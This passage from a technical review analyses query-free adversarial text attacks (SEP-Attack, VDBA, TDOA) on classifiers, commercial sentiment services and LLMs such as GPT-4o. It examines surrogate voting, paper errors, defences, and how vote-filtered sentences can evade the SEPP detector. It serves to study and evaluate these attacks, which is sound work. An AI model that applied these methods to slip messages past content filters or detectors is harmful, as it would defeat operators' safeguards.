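δ = Σₙ wₙ × [pₙ(correct label) − highest pₙ of any wrong label]

Here pₙ is the probability that surrogate n assigns to a label, and wₙ is the surrogate's weight. The margin in brackets is positive if the surrogate is right and negative if it is wrong. When there are more than two labels, the margin is more informative than the probability of the correct label. On AG News, a surrogate that gives the correct topic 0.40 is right if the other three topics get 0.20 each (a margin of 0.20), but wrong if one of them gets 0.55 (a margin of −0.15).

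An attacker who can't query the target can't find out which weights work best against it. SEP-Attack therefore uses four different weightings and generates candidates with each. To get them, it creates a pool of random weightings and draws a varied subset with a determinantal point process, a sampling method that recommender systems use to avoid suggesting near-duplicates. The method computes K = W × Wᵀ, where W is a matrix with one weighting in each row. The probability of choosing a subset E is proportional to det(K_E), the determinant of the submatrix of K whose rows and columns correspond to E.

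For two weightings u and v, this determinant is

|u|² × |v|² − (u · v)²,

which is zero if they are multiples of each other. The weightings (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) have a determinant of about 0.67. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) it is about 0.01, so the method would rarely choose that pair. With four surrogates, any set of more than four weightings has a determinant of zero, so four is the largest set the method can draw. Liu and colleagues print the probability as det(K_E) divided by det(K), but det(K) is itself zero if the pool is larger than four. The standard formula divides by det(K + I), where I is the identity matrix. The divisor doesn't affect which subsets are more likely than others.

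For each weighting, the attack repeats three steps ten times:

1. Delete each word in turn and rank the words by how low δ falls without them.
2. Work down the ranking, replacing each word with the synonym that lowers δ most, until 20% of the words are different from the original.
3. Put original words back one at a time, always choosing the word whose return leaves δ lowest, until the changes are down to 15%.

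In a 100-word review, the attack replaces 20 words and then restores about five. Each new round starts from the result of the last.

Going up to 20% and then back to 15% is meant to compensate for errors in the ranking. The ranking measures a word's importance by deleting it from the original text, but the text changes with every replacement. Replacing a word that looked important at the start may contribute nothing once its neighbours have been replaced. An attack that stopped at 15% would keep that replacement, whereas SEP-Attack can undo it because restoring the original word hardly raises δ.

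Before turning the importance scores into probabilities, Liu and colleagues multiply them by 10^⌈log₁₀(max − min)⌉ to widen the gaps between similar scores. The exponent is probably missing a minus sign. If the scores span 0.03, the printed formula gives a factor of 0.1, which narrows the gaps. With the minus sign, the factor would be 10.

### Choosing ten candidates out of forty

Four weightings and ten rounds produce 40 candidates for each text, of which SEP-Attack submits ten. It ranks the candidates by how well slightly altered versions of each one fool the surrogates. This ranking is the closest the method comes to filtering finished sentences. The reasoning, which comes from attacks on images, is that a candidate that still works after small changes is more likely to transfer because it is less likely to depend on a quirk of the surrogates.

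The attack makes a candidate's neighbours by picking some of the replaced words at random and swapping each, one at a time, for the closest synonym of the original word. It then averages δ over the neighbours, weighting all surrogates equally, and submits the ten candidates with the lowest averages.

The number of neighbours is 2% of the text's length in words, rounded up. An average Yelp review has four neighbours and an average IMDB review has five. A text of up to 50 words, such as a typical MR sentence or AG News item, has only one, so the "average" for short texts is usually a measurement of one randomly chosen neighbour.

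The method can also fail to distinguish candidates. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the attack replaced only "wonderful" with "extraordinaire" in "it's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. Suppose another candidate used "marvellous" instead. If "closest" means closest to the original word, both candidates have the same neighbour, which is the original sentence with "wonderful" replaced by its nearest synonym. The two candidates would tie, even if only one of them fooled the surrogates.

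### Results with ten tries

Liu and colleagues took 500 texts from each of four datasets and attacked BERT, an LSTM and a CNN. The surrogates for each target were the other two models plus ALBERT and RoBERTa, so they wrote and selected the candidates without using the target. The next table shows the success rates against BERT. SEP-Attack succeeds if any of its ten sentences fools BERT. The results for "HAWR" and "Kwon and Lee" come from Liu and colleagues' reruns of those methods, also with a budget of ten. The last column shows the best of six attacks that may query BERT 100 times.

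| Dataset | SEP-Attack | HAWR | Kwon and Lee | Best with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 38.0% | 19.1% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 12.7% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 25.9% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

SEP-Attack had the highest success rate in every comparison. Against the LSTM, it succeeded on 78.5% of MR sentences, 63.2% of AG News items, 93.6% of Yelp reviews and 99.5% of IMDB reviews. Against the CNN, the rates were 75.9%, 63.7%, 82.9% and 98.8%.

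The high rates on long texts are partly due to the word limit being a percentage of the text's length. A 15% limit allows three replacements in an average MR sentence, six in an AG News item and 32 in an IMDB review. An attacker who can replace 32 words has many more chances to find words that the target relies on.

Long texts also handicap the attacks that query the target. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn, which takes about 215 queries for an average IMDB review. With a budget of 100, it runs out before it finishes the ranking, which is the main reason its success rate on IMDB is 7.1%. It comes much closer to SEP-Attack on MR, where the ranking takes about 20 queries. There it fooled the LSTM on 76.1% of sentences, 2.4 percentage points less than SEP-Attack. The comparison is fair for an attacker limited to 100 queries, but it doesn't show that SEP-Attack would beat the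 same methods if they had as many queries as they need.

Liu and colleagues report accuracies on MR of 96.7% for BERT and 94.6% for the CNN before the attack. In the original TextFooler experiments, BERT reached only 86.0% on the same dataset. Some of the test sentences may also have been in the training data, which could explain the difference. If so, the surrogates and the target learned from some of the sentences under attack, which an outside attacker couldn't arrange. The rates on MR might then be different for new sentences, though it is hard to predict in which direction.

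### Why the reruns fall short of the original figures

Kwon and Lee's method succeeded 71.64% of the time in their own experiments, but no more than 53.0% of the time in the reruns on two collections of film reviews, MR and IMDB. On MR, its success rates were 19.1% against BERT, 26.2% against the LSTM and 22.2% against the CNN. On IMDB, they were 37.4%, 46.5% and 53.0%, respectively.

The most obvious possible explanation is the word limit. TextFooler normally continues until the label changes or it has no more words to try. A 15% limit allows three replacements in an average MR sentence, which makes it difficult to fool four surrogates at once. The surrogates also differed. The original comparison used a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, whereas the reruns against BERT used ALBERT, RoBERTa, the LSTM and the CNN.

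The denominators could also differ. Liu and colleagues count every text that the target originally classified correctly. If Kwon and Lee counted only the reviews for which their attack fooled all the surrogates, the same attack would score higher in their experiments.

Allowing ten tries helps SEP-Attack more than TextFooler. Liu and colleagues point out that TextFooler makes only one pass through a text, which normally leaves it with one sentence to send. Some of SEP-Attack's lead on MR therefore probably comes from sending ten different sentences. They report that SEP-Attack remains effective with five tries.

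The best comparison for HAWR is on AG News with BERT as the target. Yuan and colleagues, who developed these replacement rules, reported 33.0%, and the rerun reached 22.4%. The drop of 10.6 points is unsurprising because the rerun could change at most 15% of the words, half the original limit.

The drop for other targets is much larger. The original average was 69.0%, for a pool of models that were nearly all LSTMs and CNNs. In the reruns, HAWR fooled the LSTM on 23.5% of AG News items and the CNN on 22.2%. The choice of surrogates may explain the drop. Yuan and colleagues had picked surrogates to cover the original pool. When Liu and colleagues attacked the LSTM, three of their four surrogates were transformers from the BERT family, and only the CNN was an older type. Rules that work on BERT-family models may not be the best ones for an LSTM, which often relies on a few keywords.

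The original figures can still be correct, but they apply only to particular targets, limits and surrogates. Attacks on images have the same problem. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) compared ensemble attacks in 17 settings and found that existing methods fail to generalise to the harder ones. It also found that refining such an attack with a few queries brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims.

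### What selection adds

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of SEP-Attack to see how much each contributes. The part most relevant to a majority filter is the step that selects ten of 40 candidates. Without it, the success rate against BERT on AG News fell from 58.8% to 58.4%. BERT classifies 93.0% of the 500 news items correctly, so about 465 were attacked, and the drop is two items.

The published result for Yelp is much better, probably because of an error. The ablation table gives 92.7% without selection and 99.1% with it, a gain of 6.4 points. Everywhere else, Liu and colleagues report 93.0% for the full attack on Yelp with the same settings, and 99.1% is their result for IMDB. If 93.0% is correct, the gain on Yelp is 0.3 points, or one or two reviews.

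The whole row may also belong to IMDB and be mislabelled, since Liu and colleagues mention three datasets in this experiment but the table shows two. Selection would then add 6.4 points on IMDB. However, the 92.7% fits Yelp better, because the rate on Yelp stayed between 92.7% and 93.0% when they varied the number of neighbours from none to 30% of the text's length. On AG News it stayed between 58.2% and 58.8%, and the largest neighbourhood did no better than none.

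The other parts of the attack contribute more. Replacing the diverse weightings with random ones lowered the success rate by 1.5 points on AG News and by 3.3 on Yelp, again taking 93.0% as the correct figure. Letting the attack temporarily replace extra words had the largest effect. The next table shows the results when Liu and colleagues varied how far the attack could go before it had to restore words.

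| Temporary limit on changed words | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 50.2% | 86.7% |
| 20% | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| 22.5% | 59.6% | 94.2% |

Going from 17.5% to 20% added 8.6 points on AG News, about 20 times as much as selection did. The final sentences had to meet the same 15% limit in every row, so this gain comes entirely from a better search for words to replace.

Selection had little room to help in this test, which allowed ten submissions per text. Suppose four of a text's 40 candidates would fool the target. Ten candidates chosen at random include at least one of the four 70% of the time, so perfect selection could add at most 30 percentage points. If 20 of the 40 would work, a random ten almost never misses them all, and selection adds almost nothing. Selection can help most when the attacker has only one try. A random choice from the text with four good candidates then succeeds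 10% of the time, so perfect selection could add 90 points.

The experiment also tests the ranking by neighbours, not the majority filter, because nobody counted how many surrogates each candidate fooled. Counting would probably not have separated these candidates very well. SEP-Attack spends ten rounds lowering the surrogates' combined margin, so many of the 40 candidates may already fool at least half of the surrogates, which is all the filter requires. Votes should be more useful for candidates written against one model or none, because the votes can then add information that wasn't used to write the candidates.

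## Tests on unfamiliar and defended targets

In most of the experiments so far, the surrogates and the target were trained on the same dataset. Someone attacking a commercial service usually doesn't know what data its model was trained on, or even whether it is a classifier like BERT or a large language model prompted to classify texts. The operator may also have trained the model to resist altered texts, or may compare its answers with those of other models.

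### Surrogates trained on the texts under attack

An attacker without any training data still has the texts to be altered. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, use only these texts, without labels, in their Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack (VDBA). The procedure is:

1. Turn each text into a list of numbers with T5, a public pre-trained language model.
2. Sort the texts into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that puts similar lists together, and treat the groups as labels.
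3. Train a surrogate to predict which group a text belongs to.
4. Split each group in two and train another surrogate on each split, then repeat this once more.
5. Run five existing attack programs against every surrogate.
6. Send the target the candidate with the best score.

The groups have no fixed meaning. They might be positive and negative reviews, or comedies and thrillers. Wang and colleagues assume that an edit that moves a text from one broad group to the other will usually change the target's finer label too. They note, however, that a neutral text may end up in the positive group, and an edit that moves it to the negative group can leave the target's label at "neutral". The extra surrogates are meant to help with such texts by drawing the boundaries between groups in other places. Wang and colleagues count eight surrogates after three rounds, although one, two and four add up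 to seven.

VDBA doesn't count votes. Each candidate gets a score only from the surrogate it was written against:

score = 3 × (fall in the probability of the original group) + (similarity to the original text).

A candidate must lower the probability by at least 0.35 and have a similarity of at least 0.85. If one candidate lowers the probability by 0.5 with a similarity of 0.97, and another lowers it by 0.8 with a similarity of 0.86, they score 2.47 and 3.26, and the attacker sends the second. A majority filter would make little sense here, because the surrogates perform different classification tasks. A surrogate that learned to divide the first group was not trained on any texts from the second.

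Wang and colleagues support the use of many surrogates with a theorem. As the number of surrogates grows, the best of their candidates becomes increasingly likely to beat any given one. The theorem assumes that the attacker can pick the best candidate, but an attacker who can't query the target doesn't know which one that is, and a filter is meant to find it.

The main tests used SST5, which has sentences from film reviews with five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", and Emotion, which has Twitter messages labelled with one of six emotions. The table shows the success rates for different sources of surrogate data. GoEmotions has comments with 28 labels, mostly emotions, and MR is the set of film-review sentences described earlier.

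| Texts used to train the surrogates | SST5, RoBERTa | SST5, DistilBERT | Emotion, RoBERTa | Emotion, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the texts under attack | 45.03% | 52.08% | 42.05% | 43.15% |
| 40 of them | 38.51% | 46.61% | 33.25% | 33.30% |
| Five of them | 36.53% | 45.27% | 27.55% | 27.35% |
| GoEmotions | 39.46% | 50.36% | 30.15% | 33.60% |
| MR | 40.00% | 49.82% | 31.05% | 32.45% |

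VDBA is query-free because it writes and chooses its sentences without using the target's answers. On AG News it succeeded 46.33% of the time against DistilBERT and 41.51% against RoBERTa. The best of eight attacks that could query the target up to 35 times per text reached 43.71% and 39.78%. A minor caveat is that Wang and colleagues chose three rounds and five attack programs by comparing how well different settings worked on the targets, which a real attacker couldn't do.

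A larger concern is that the paper counts an attack as a success if the target's answer changes at all, so a move from "positive" to "very positive" is enough. VDBA's success rates on Emotion are all multiples of 0.05%, which suggests that they are calculated over the whole test set of 2,000 messages, including any that the target misclassified before the attack.

The number of labels also seems to matter a lot. Wang and colleagues attacked SST5 sentences on versions of RoBERTa trained on other data. The attack changed the answer 33.76% of the time on a model trained with three labels for financial news, and 85.68% of the time on one trained with GoEmotions' 28 labels. The rate was only 19.37% on a model trained to sort questions into six types, but none of those types is a correct label for a film review. These rates count any change of answer, so they probably overstate how often VDBA would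 change a model's answer from positive to negative.

### How much the surrogates contribute

With only five texts for training its surrogates, VDBA still changed DistilBERT's answer on 45.27% of SST5 sentences, 6.81 points fewer than with all 2,210 texts. This is surprisingly good, because surrogates trained on five texts learn next to nothing about sentiment. VDBA trains in batches of 32 texts and goes through the data twice, so five texts fit in one batch and each surrogate gets only two small adjustments. Five texts also allow at most four splits into two groups, so there can't have been eight different surrogates.

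Much of VDBA's success may therefore come from the edits themselves rather than from the information the surrogates provide about the task. In Jin and colleagues' test, even random word changes made about a fifth of BERT's correct answers wrong, with only two labels to choose from. Measuring the surrogates' contribution would require a control, which the table lacks, that replaces the same number of words at random in the SST5 sentences and counts how often the five-grade answer changes.

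Wang and colleagues varied the number of rounds, and so the number of surrogates. With one surrogate, VDBA succeeded on 32.29% of SST5 sentences against RoBERTa. Two rounds gave 37.68%, three gave 45.03% and four gave 58.42%. Average similarity to the original fell from 0.962 to 0.916 over the same range, which weakens the case for using more surrogates. The score gives three times as much weight to the fall in probability as to similarity, so choosing from more candidates tends to select a more heavily altered sentence. Going from one attack program to five raised the success rate from 23.71% to 45.03% and also increased similarity.

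### Labels taken from the target

Another way to train a surrogate without the target's data is to query the target for a few labels. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, TDOA, for targets whose answers don't come from a fixed list. A language model given the choices "Joy", "Love" and "Anger" sometimes answers "Happy" instead, and some classifiers give a text several labels at once.

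TDOA submits 50 texts to the target and records the labels. It converts each text and its labels into two lists of numbers, joins the lists, and sorts the results into three groups with K-means. Labels such as "Joy" and "Happy" should end up in the same group, so the groups give the attacker a small, stable set of labels. TDOA then trains a single surrogate to predict the group from the text alone.

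To alter a new text, TDOA finds the group whose average is farthest from it and tries to push the text in that direction. The priority of a word is

(probability of the farthest group without the word) − (probability of the farthest group with it).

In the paper's example, "Mike hate this awful food", the farthest group has an initial probability of 0.06. Deleting "hate" or "awful" raises this probability most, so the attack replaces those words first, starting by changing "hate" to "abhor". The attack stops when the surrogate's prediction changes or when similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

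The attack uses 50 queries for training, but the published tables count only the one or five queries per text made with the finished sentences. Those 50 add little per text when spread over thousands of texts, but they make up nearly all the queries when someone wants to get a single message past a filter. With only one surrogate, a majority filter would add nothing, because every candidate that fooled the surrogate would pass.

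TDOA did worse when Wang and colleagues replaced this surrogate with apparently better ones. When they attacked classifiers trained on GoEmotions using surrogates trained on the same dataset, the share of original labels removed fell by an average of 26.15 percentage points. When they used Anthropic's Claude as the surrogate against OpenAI's language models, the share fell by 22.95 points. If transfer depended mainly on resemblance to the target, one would expect these surrogates to have worked better.

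The stopping rule may explain this, because the attack stops once the classifier changes its answer. A classifier with 28 fine labels may do so after one minor edit, while a surrogate with three broad groups needs larger edits. The sentences written with the replacement surrogates were slightly closer to the originals, by 0.01 on the similarity scale.

### Commercial sentiment services

Liu and colleagues also tested SEP-Attack on the sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud, whose training data is unknown. They picked 100 Yelp reviews at random, generated adversarial sentences using ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN as surrogates, and sent ten sentences per review. LeapAttack and HQA-Attack, the strongest query-based attacks in the table, use only the labels the target returns.

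| Attack | Submissions per review | Alibaba | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 64.1% | 75.3% |
| Kwon and Lee | 10 | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| HAWR | 10 | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| LeapAttack | 100 | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 100 | 55.4% | 37.1% |

SEP-Attack's success rates are consistent with 59 successes among 92 correctly classified reviews on Alibaba and 73 among 97 on Google. If so, it beat LeapAttack on Alibaba by four reviews, which is too few to say which attack is better. On Google it succeeded on about twice as many reviews as HQA-Attack, a difference too large to be due to chance. The limit of 100 queries again weakens the attacks that query the target.

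The method clearly outperforms the two older ensemble attacks on both services, although they also had up to ten tries. Those attacks succeeded only 9.8% to 18.6% of the time, so using several surrogates is not enough by itself to attack a commercial service effectively.

SEP-Attack succeeded on 93.0% of Yelp reviews against BERT. Its success rate was 18 to 29 percentage points lower against services whose data and design were unknown, but for most reviews at least one sentence still fooled the service. The rates for the services apply only to the versions that Liu and colleagues tested, since an operator can replace its model at any time.

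### Language models as targets

A language model can classify reviews without training on labelled ones, which makes it a very different target from BERT. Liu and colleagues attacked three language models with the same four surrogates.

| Target | AG News: accuracy before attack | AG News: SEP-Attack | Yelp: accuracy before attack | Yelp: SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 97.1% | 93.0% |
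| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 95.0% | 64.4% |

The older ensemble attacks fooled the language models at most 20.4% of the time on AG News and 22.3% on Yelp. SEP-Attack's sentences fooled them much more often, though less often than they fooled BERT. So surrogates trained on labelled texts share some weaknesses with models that classify by instruction. On AG News, the language models were harder to fool than BERT but less accurate before the attack. GPT-3.5 would classify about 56% of the news items correctly after the attack (82.4% × 0.677), compared with 38% for BERT.

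Some of these successes may have little to do with the attack, because a language model can answer differently when it receives the same text twice, and SEP-Attack needs only one wrong answer in ten. If a model had an independent 3% chance of a stray error on each submission, at least one of ten unaltered copies would be misclassified 26% of the time. The effect should be smaller in practice, since real errors are probably concentrated on borderline texts. Submitting each original text ten times would measure it.

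All three language models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old. The two 2025 attacks were tested on somewhat newer models. In the next table, VDBA is allowed one attempt, and TDOA is allowed one or five.

| Target | Attack | Tries | SST5 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | VDBA | 1 | 45.99% | 36.35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | VDBA | 1 | 36.91% | 29.30% |
| GPT-4o | VDBA | 1 | 35.37% | 27.65% |
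| GPT-4o | TDOA | 1 | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | TDOA | 5 | 56.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | TDOA | 1 | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | TDOA | 5 | 80.7% | 75.2% |

The 50 labels that TDOA collects from GPT-4o seem to have helped on Emotion but not on SST5, where VDBA did slightly better without any. Trying more sentences per text helped more consistently. With five sentences instead of one, TDOA's success rate against GPT-4o on SST5 rose from 32.0% to 56.1%. It would have reached 85% if the sentences had succeeded independently, so they tend to succeed or fail together on the same text.

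TDOA misled GPT-4.1 more easily than the older OpenAI model it attacked. Five other attacks in the same test showed no consistent difference between the two models, so this result doesn't establish a trend. Two of those attacks also have identical figures on both datasets for GPT-4.1, which looks like a copying error. The success rule is loose here too. Wang and colleagues require only that the two answers differ, so a switch from "Joy" to "Happy" would count.

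OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and has replaced it several times since, so the rates in both tables can't be assumed to hold for the models in use in late 2026. But sentences written against a small surrogate changed GPT-4.1's answer about half the time, which shows that its size and general ability didn't protect it.

### Targets trained to resist

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. The operator attacks the classifier, gives the altered texts their original labels, and trains the classifier on them along with the ordinary data. Liu and colleagues defended BERT this way with texts from HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose replacements.

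The tests also included SHIELD, a defense that Le, Park and Lee introduced in 2022. It replaces the classifier's last layer with several "expert" layers and combines their predictions using weights that depend partly on the input and partly on chance. This makes the classifier harder to attack by trial and error, because an attacker who changes a word and sees the score fall can't tell whether the edit weakened the evidence or the weights shifted.

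| Target | AG News: accuracy before attack | AG News: SEP-Attack | IMDB: accuracy before attack | IMDB: SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 93.0% | 58.8% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| BERT trained on HotFlip texts | 91.6% | 33.3% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| BERT with SHIELD | 88.0% | 47.1% | 88.0% | 97.9% |

On AG News, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by 25.5 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The model would classify about 61% of the news items correctly after the attack, up from 38% without it. The same defence was much less effective on IMDB. The longer reviews again let the attack replace many more words, which gives it more ways to evade whatever the model learned from HotFlip.

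SHIELD did little against SEP-Attack, as expected, because it works by confusing attacks that query the target, and SEP-Attack never reads the target's scores. Some attacks that do query the target became much less successful on IMDB. TextBugger's success rate, for instance, fell from 13.6% to 4.5%, and that of DeepWordBug, which mainly alters characters, fell from 16.5% to 4.8%. SHIELD's randomness may even help an attacker who gets ten tries, because a sentence that narrowly fails under one set of weights could succeed under another.

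Adversarial training also weakened VDBA. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on texts from the same five attack programs that VDBA uses, VDBA's success rate fell from 49.81% to 22.27% on SST5 and from 46.20% to 23.85% on Emotion. This test favoured the defender, who knew which programs the attacker would run. The training would probably help less if the defender guessed wrong.

An operator can defend a language model by changing its input, without changing the model. A self-reminder adds a warning about altered texts before and after the input. A paraphrase defence uses another language model to rewrite the text first, which may remove the words the attack depends on. The table shows how often TDOA succeeded with one try.

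| Target and dataset | No defence | Self-reminder | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o, SST5 | 32.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SST5 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 44.3% |

Paraphrasing worked better than the warning in every case, with much larger gains on Emotion than on SST5. Some of the remaining label changes may come from the paraphrasing itself, since it can easily turn a "very positive" sentence into a "positive" one.

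### Detection by comparing classifiers

An operator can also run several classifiers, as the attacker does, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a text has been altered. SEPP (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) is based on the assumption that an altered text fools the classifier it was written against but not the others.

The main version of SEPP uses five classifiers: a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM and three large transformers. One neural network predicts which of the five is under attack. For each text, SEPP compares the probability that this suspected target gives its predicted label with the probability that each of the other four gives the same label. It also counts how many of the four predict a different label. Another small neural network uses the four differences and the count to predict whether the target is wrong. If so, SEPP replaces the target's answer with the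 average of the other four.

In one example, the CNN and four other classifiers all correctly labelled a review negative, with similar probabilities. The attack then replaced "script" with "hand" and "ace" with "genius". The CNN switched to positive with a probability of 0.58, but the other four disagreed, and one gave "positive" a probability of only 0.11. The gap between those two probabilities is 0.47, although the paper prints it as 0.57.

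When Nguyen-Son and colleagues used PWWS to attack the CNN on IMDB reviews, its accuracy fell to 22.9%. SEPP raised it to 94.0% and detected the altered reviews at a rate of 96.3%. Much of the recovery comes from using predictions from better models. Averaging the five classifiers' probabilities, without any detector, reached 92.6%, and combining the CNN with RoBERTa alone reached 95.7%. When SEPP was trained only on attacks against a different classifier, it did worse than plain averaging in three of four tests.

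Sentences that pass a majority filter should be much harder for SEPP to catch, because the filter selects sentences that violate SEPP's assumption. Suppose an altered text fools the target and three of the four other classifiers. Only one classifier then disagrees with the target, which also happens when the target is right and one of the others makes an ordinary mistake. Even if SEPP flagged the text, its correction could fail. If the four other classifiers assign the correct label probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.425, so in a two-label task the wrong label stands.

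The invented voting example, in which 10% of candidates exploit a shared weakness, gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose a detector raises the alarm when at least three of four comparison classifiers disagree with the target. Of the candidates that fool the target, it would catch 57% if the attacker applied no filter, but only 12% if the attacker first applied a two-of-three filter, even though the detector and the filter have no models in common. Almost all the candidates that pass the filter and fool the target exploit a shared weakness, so they usually fool most of the comparison classifiers too.

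The defence experiments by Nguyen-Son and colleagues used sentences altered to fool one classifier at a time, so they don't test this directly, but one of them suggests the same result. In that experiment, they used TextFooler to attack BERT on SST-2, a two-label set of short film-review texts, and compared six classifiers. A majority vote of the six was right on 89.8% of the original sentences but only 43.2% of the altered ones. On more than half of the altered sentences, therefore, at least three of the six classifiers must have been wrong, which is the majority filter's threshold for six models. SEPP's accuracy on the altered sentences was 63.4%, far below the 94.0% it reached on IMDB, although nobody had selected them for fooling several models.

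A direct test would send SEPP two groups of sentences that fool the target, one chosen by votes and one not, and compare how many it catches from each. The comparison classifiers should be models that the attacker didn't use as surrogates. An operator could improve the odds of detection by including a classifier that reads single characters, since Yuan and colleagues found that sentences written against word-based models transfer poorly to character-based ones.

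## Whether the surviving sentences keep their meaning

A vote among surrogates can't distinguish a sentence that misleads classifiers from one whose meaning has changed. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a positive review, accurate classifiers will all correctly switch to "negative". The sentence then passes the majority filter, even though it isn't a valid adversarial sentence. More accurate surrogates make the problem worse because their predictions change more reliably on such sentences.

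### Adding changed meanings to the voting example

Suppose the invented example used earlier to explain voting had three groups of candidates instead of two. In the first group, 5% of candidates, the meaning has changed, and each candidate has a 0.9 chance of changing any given model's label. Another 10% exploit a weakness the models share, and their chance is 0.7. The remaining 85% depend on the quirks of one model, and their chance is 0.1.

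A candidate with changed meaning passes a two-of-three filter with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. The probabilities for the other groups are 0.784 and 0.028, as before. The share of all candidates that pass is

0.05 × 0.972 + 0.10 × 0.784 + 0.85 × 0.028 ≈ 0.049 + 0.078 + 0.024 = 0.151.

Sentences with changed meaning therefore make up 0.049 / 0.151, or about 32%, of the survivors.

| Filter | Survivors with changed meaning | Survivors that change the target's label | Survivors that keep their meaning and fool the target |
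|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| One surrogate | 22.5% | 49.0% | 28.8% |
| At least two of three | 32.2% | 67.0% | 38.0% |
| Three of three | 50.9% | 79.5% | 33.7% |

Requiring sentences to fool all three surrogates instead of two raises the apparent success rate from 67.0% to 79.5%, but the share of valid successes falls from 38.0% to 33.7%. A researcher who counts only label changes would conclude that the stricter filter is better.

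The result depends heavily on how many candidates have changed meaning. If the share is 1% instead of 5%, and the other 4 percentage points are added to the largest group, these sentences make up only about 9% of those that pass the two-of-three filter.

### Examples that fooled several models

Chiramal and Soh report no test with human readers, and Yuan and colleagues simply describe their replacement rules as "semantics-preserving". The next table gives an informal reading of five replacements, the first three from Chiramal and Soh and the other two from Yuan and colleagues.

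| Replacement | Would a reader keep the label? | Does it read naturally? |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor stability" → "short stability" | Yes, because bankruptcy and lack of assurance remain | No |
| "poor credit history" → "short credit history" | Probably, because the rest of the note is still gloomy | Yes, but it states a different fact |
| "bore all the rest" → "yield all the rest" | Yes, because the film is still an "irritating snore fest" | No, the phrase makes no sense |
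| "cut the space agency's budget" → "contract the space agency's budget" | Yes | It is awkward but understandable |
| "President Bush" → "Chairman Bush" | Probably, if the reader recognises Bush | It is grammatical, but the title is wrong |

In all five cases, the label survives mostly because of the surrounding text. The replacements mainly introduce factual errors or bad English. A label is more likely to change when it depends on a single word. For example, when Chiramal and Soh ran PWWS on a review that praised a director's "tremendous skill", it changed the phrase to "terrible skill", which many readers would take as an insult.

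The replacements with more votes don't make more sense either. In the film review, "yield" fooled two surrogates, while "endure" and "suffer" fooled one each. Yet "endure all the rest" at least makes sense, unlike "yield all the rest". All three words are synonyms of "bear", whose past tense is "bore", so the program apparently looked up the wrong verb. For the bankruptcy text, "short" also gets more votes than "inadequate" in the appendix, although "inadequate stability" is much closer to the original. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only two texts and the paper's vote counts are inconsistent.

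Some of the rules that Yuan and colleagues derived from six surrogates also change the sentiment. One replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews, and another replaces "excruciating" with "harrowing" in negative ones. In their training data, "harrowing" appears mainly in positive reviews and "excruciating" in negative ones. This matches how people use the words, since a harrowing film can be very good. A classifier that responds to this difference has learned a real pattern in film reviews.

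### What readers make of altered sentences

The most useful human study for this question is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They showed 378 people short reviews, some unaltered and some altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. All the altered reviews had fooled DistilBERT, and participants gave the original label to 71.86% of them.

The remaining 28.14% can't all be invalid, because participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the unaltered reviews. The attacks also differed a lot:

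| Attack | Altered reviews that readers labelled as the dataset does |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% |

BAE and CLARE use a language model to find words that fit the context. "Good" and "bad" often fit the same gap equally well, which may explain why readers' answers were close to guesses. PWWS's candidates are the most similar to Chiramal and Soh's, since both are made with WordNet synonyms.

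The PWWS result gives a rough estimate of how many of its successful sentences had changed label. Suppose readers recognise the new label of a changed sentence as reliably as they recognise the label of an unaltered one. If c is the share that changed, then

0.888 × (1 − c) + 0.112 × c = 0.748,

and c is about 0.18. If changed sentences instead leave readers guessing, c is about 0.36. In the three-group example, 22.5% of the sentences that fooled one model had changed meaning, so its assumptions are not far-fetched for synonyms of this kind. Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't compare sentences that fooled one model with sentences that fooled several, so their study can't show whether votes increase the share.

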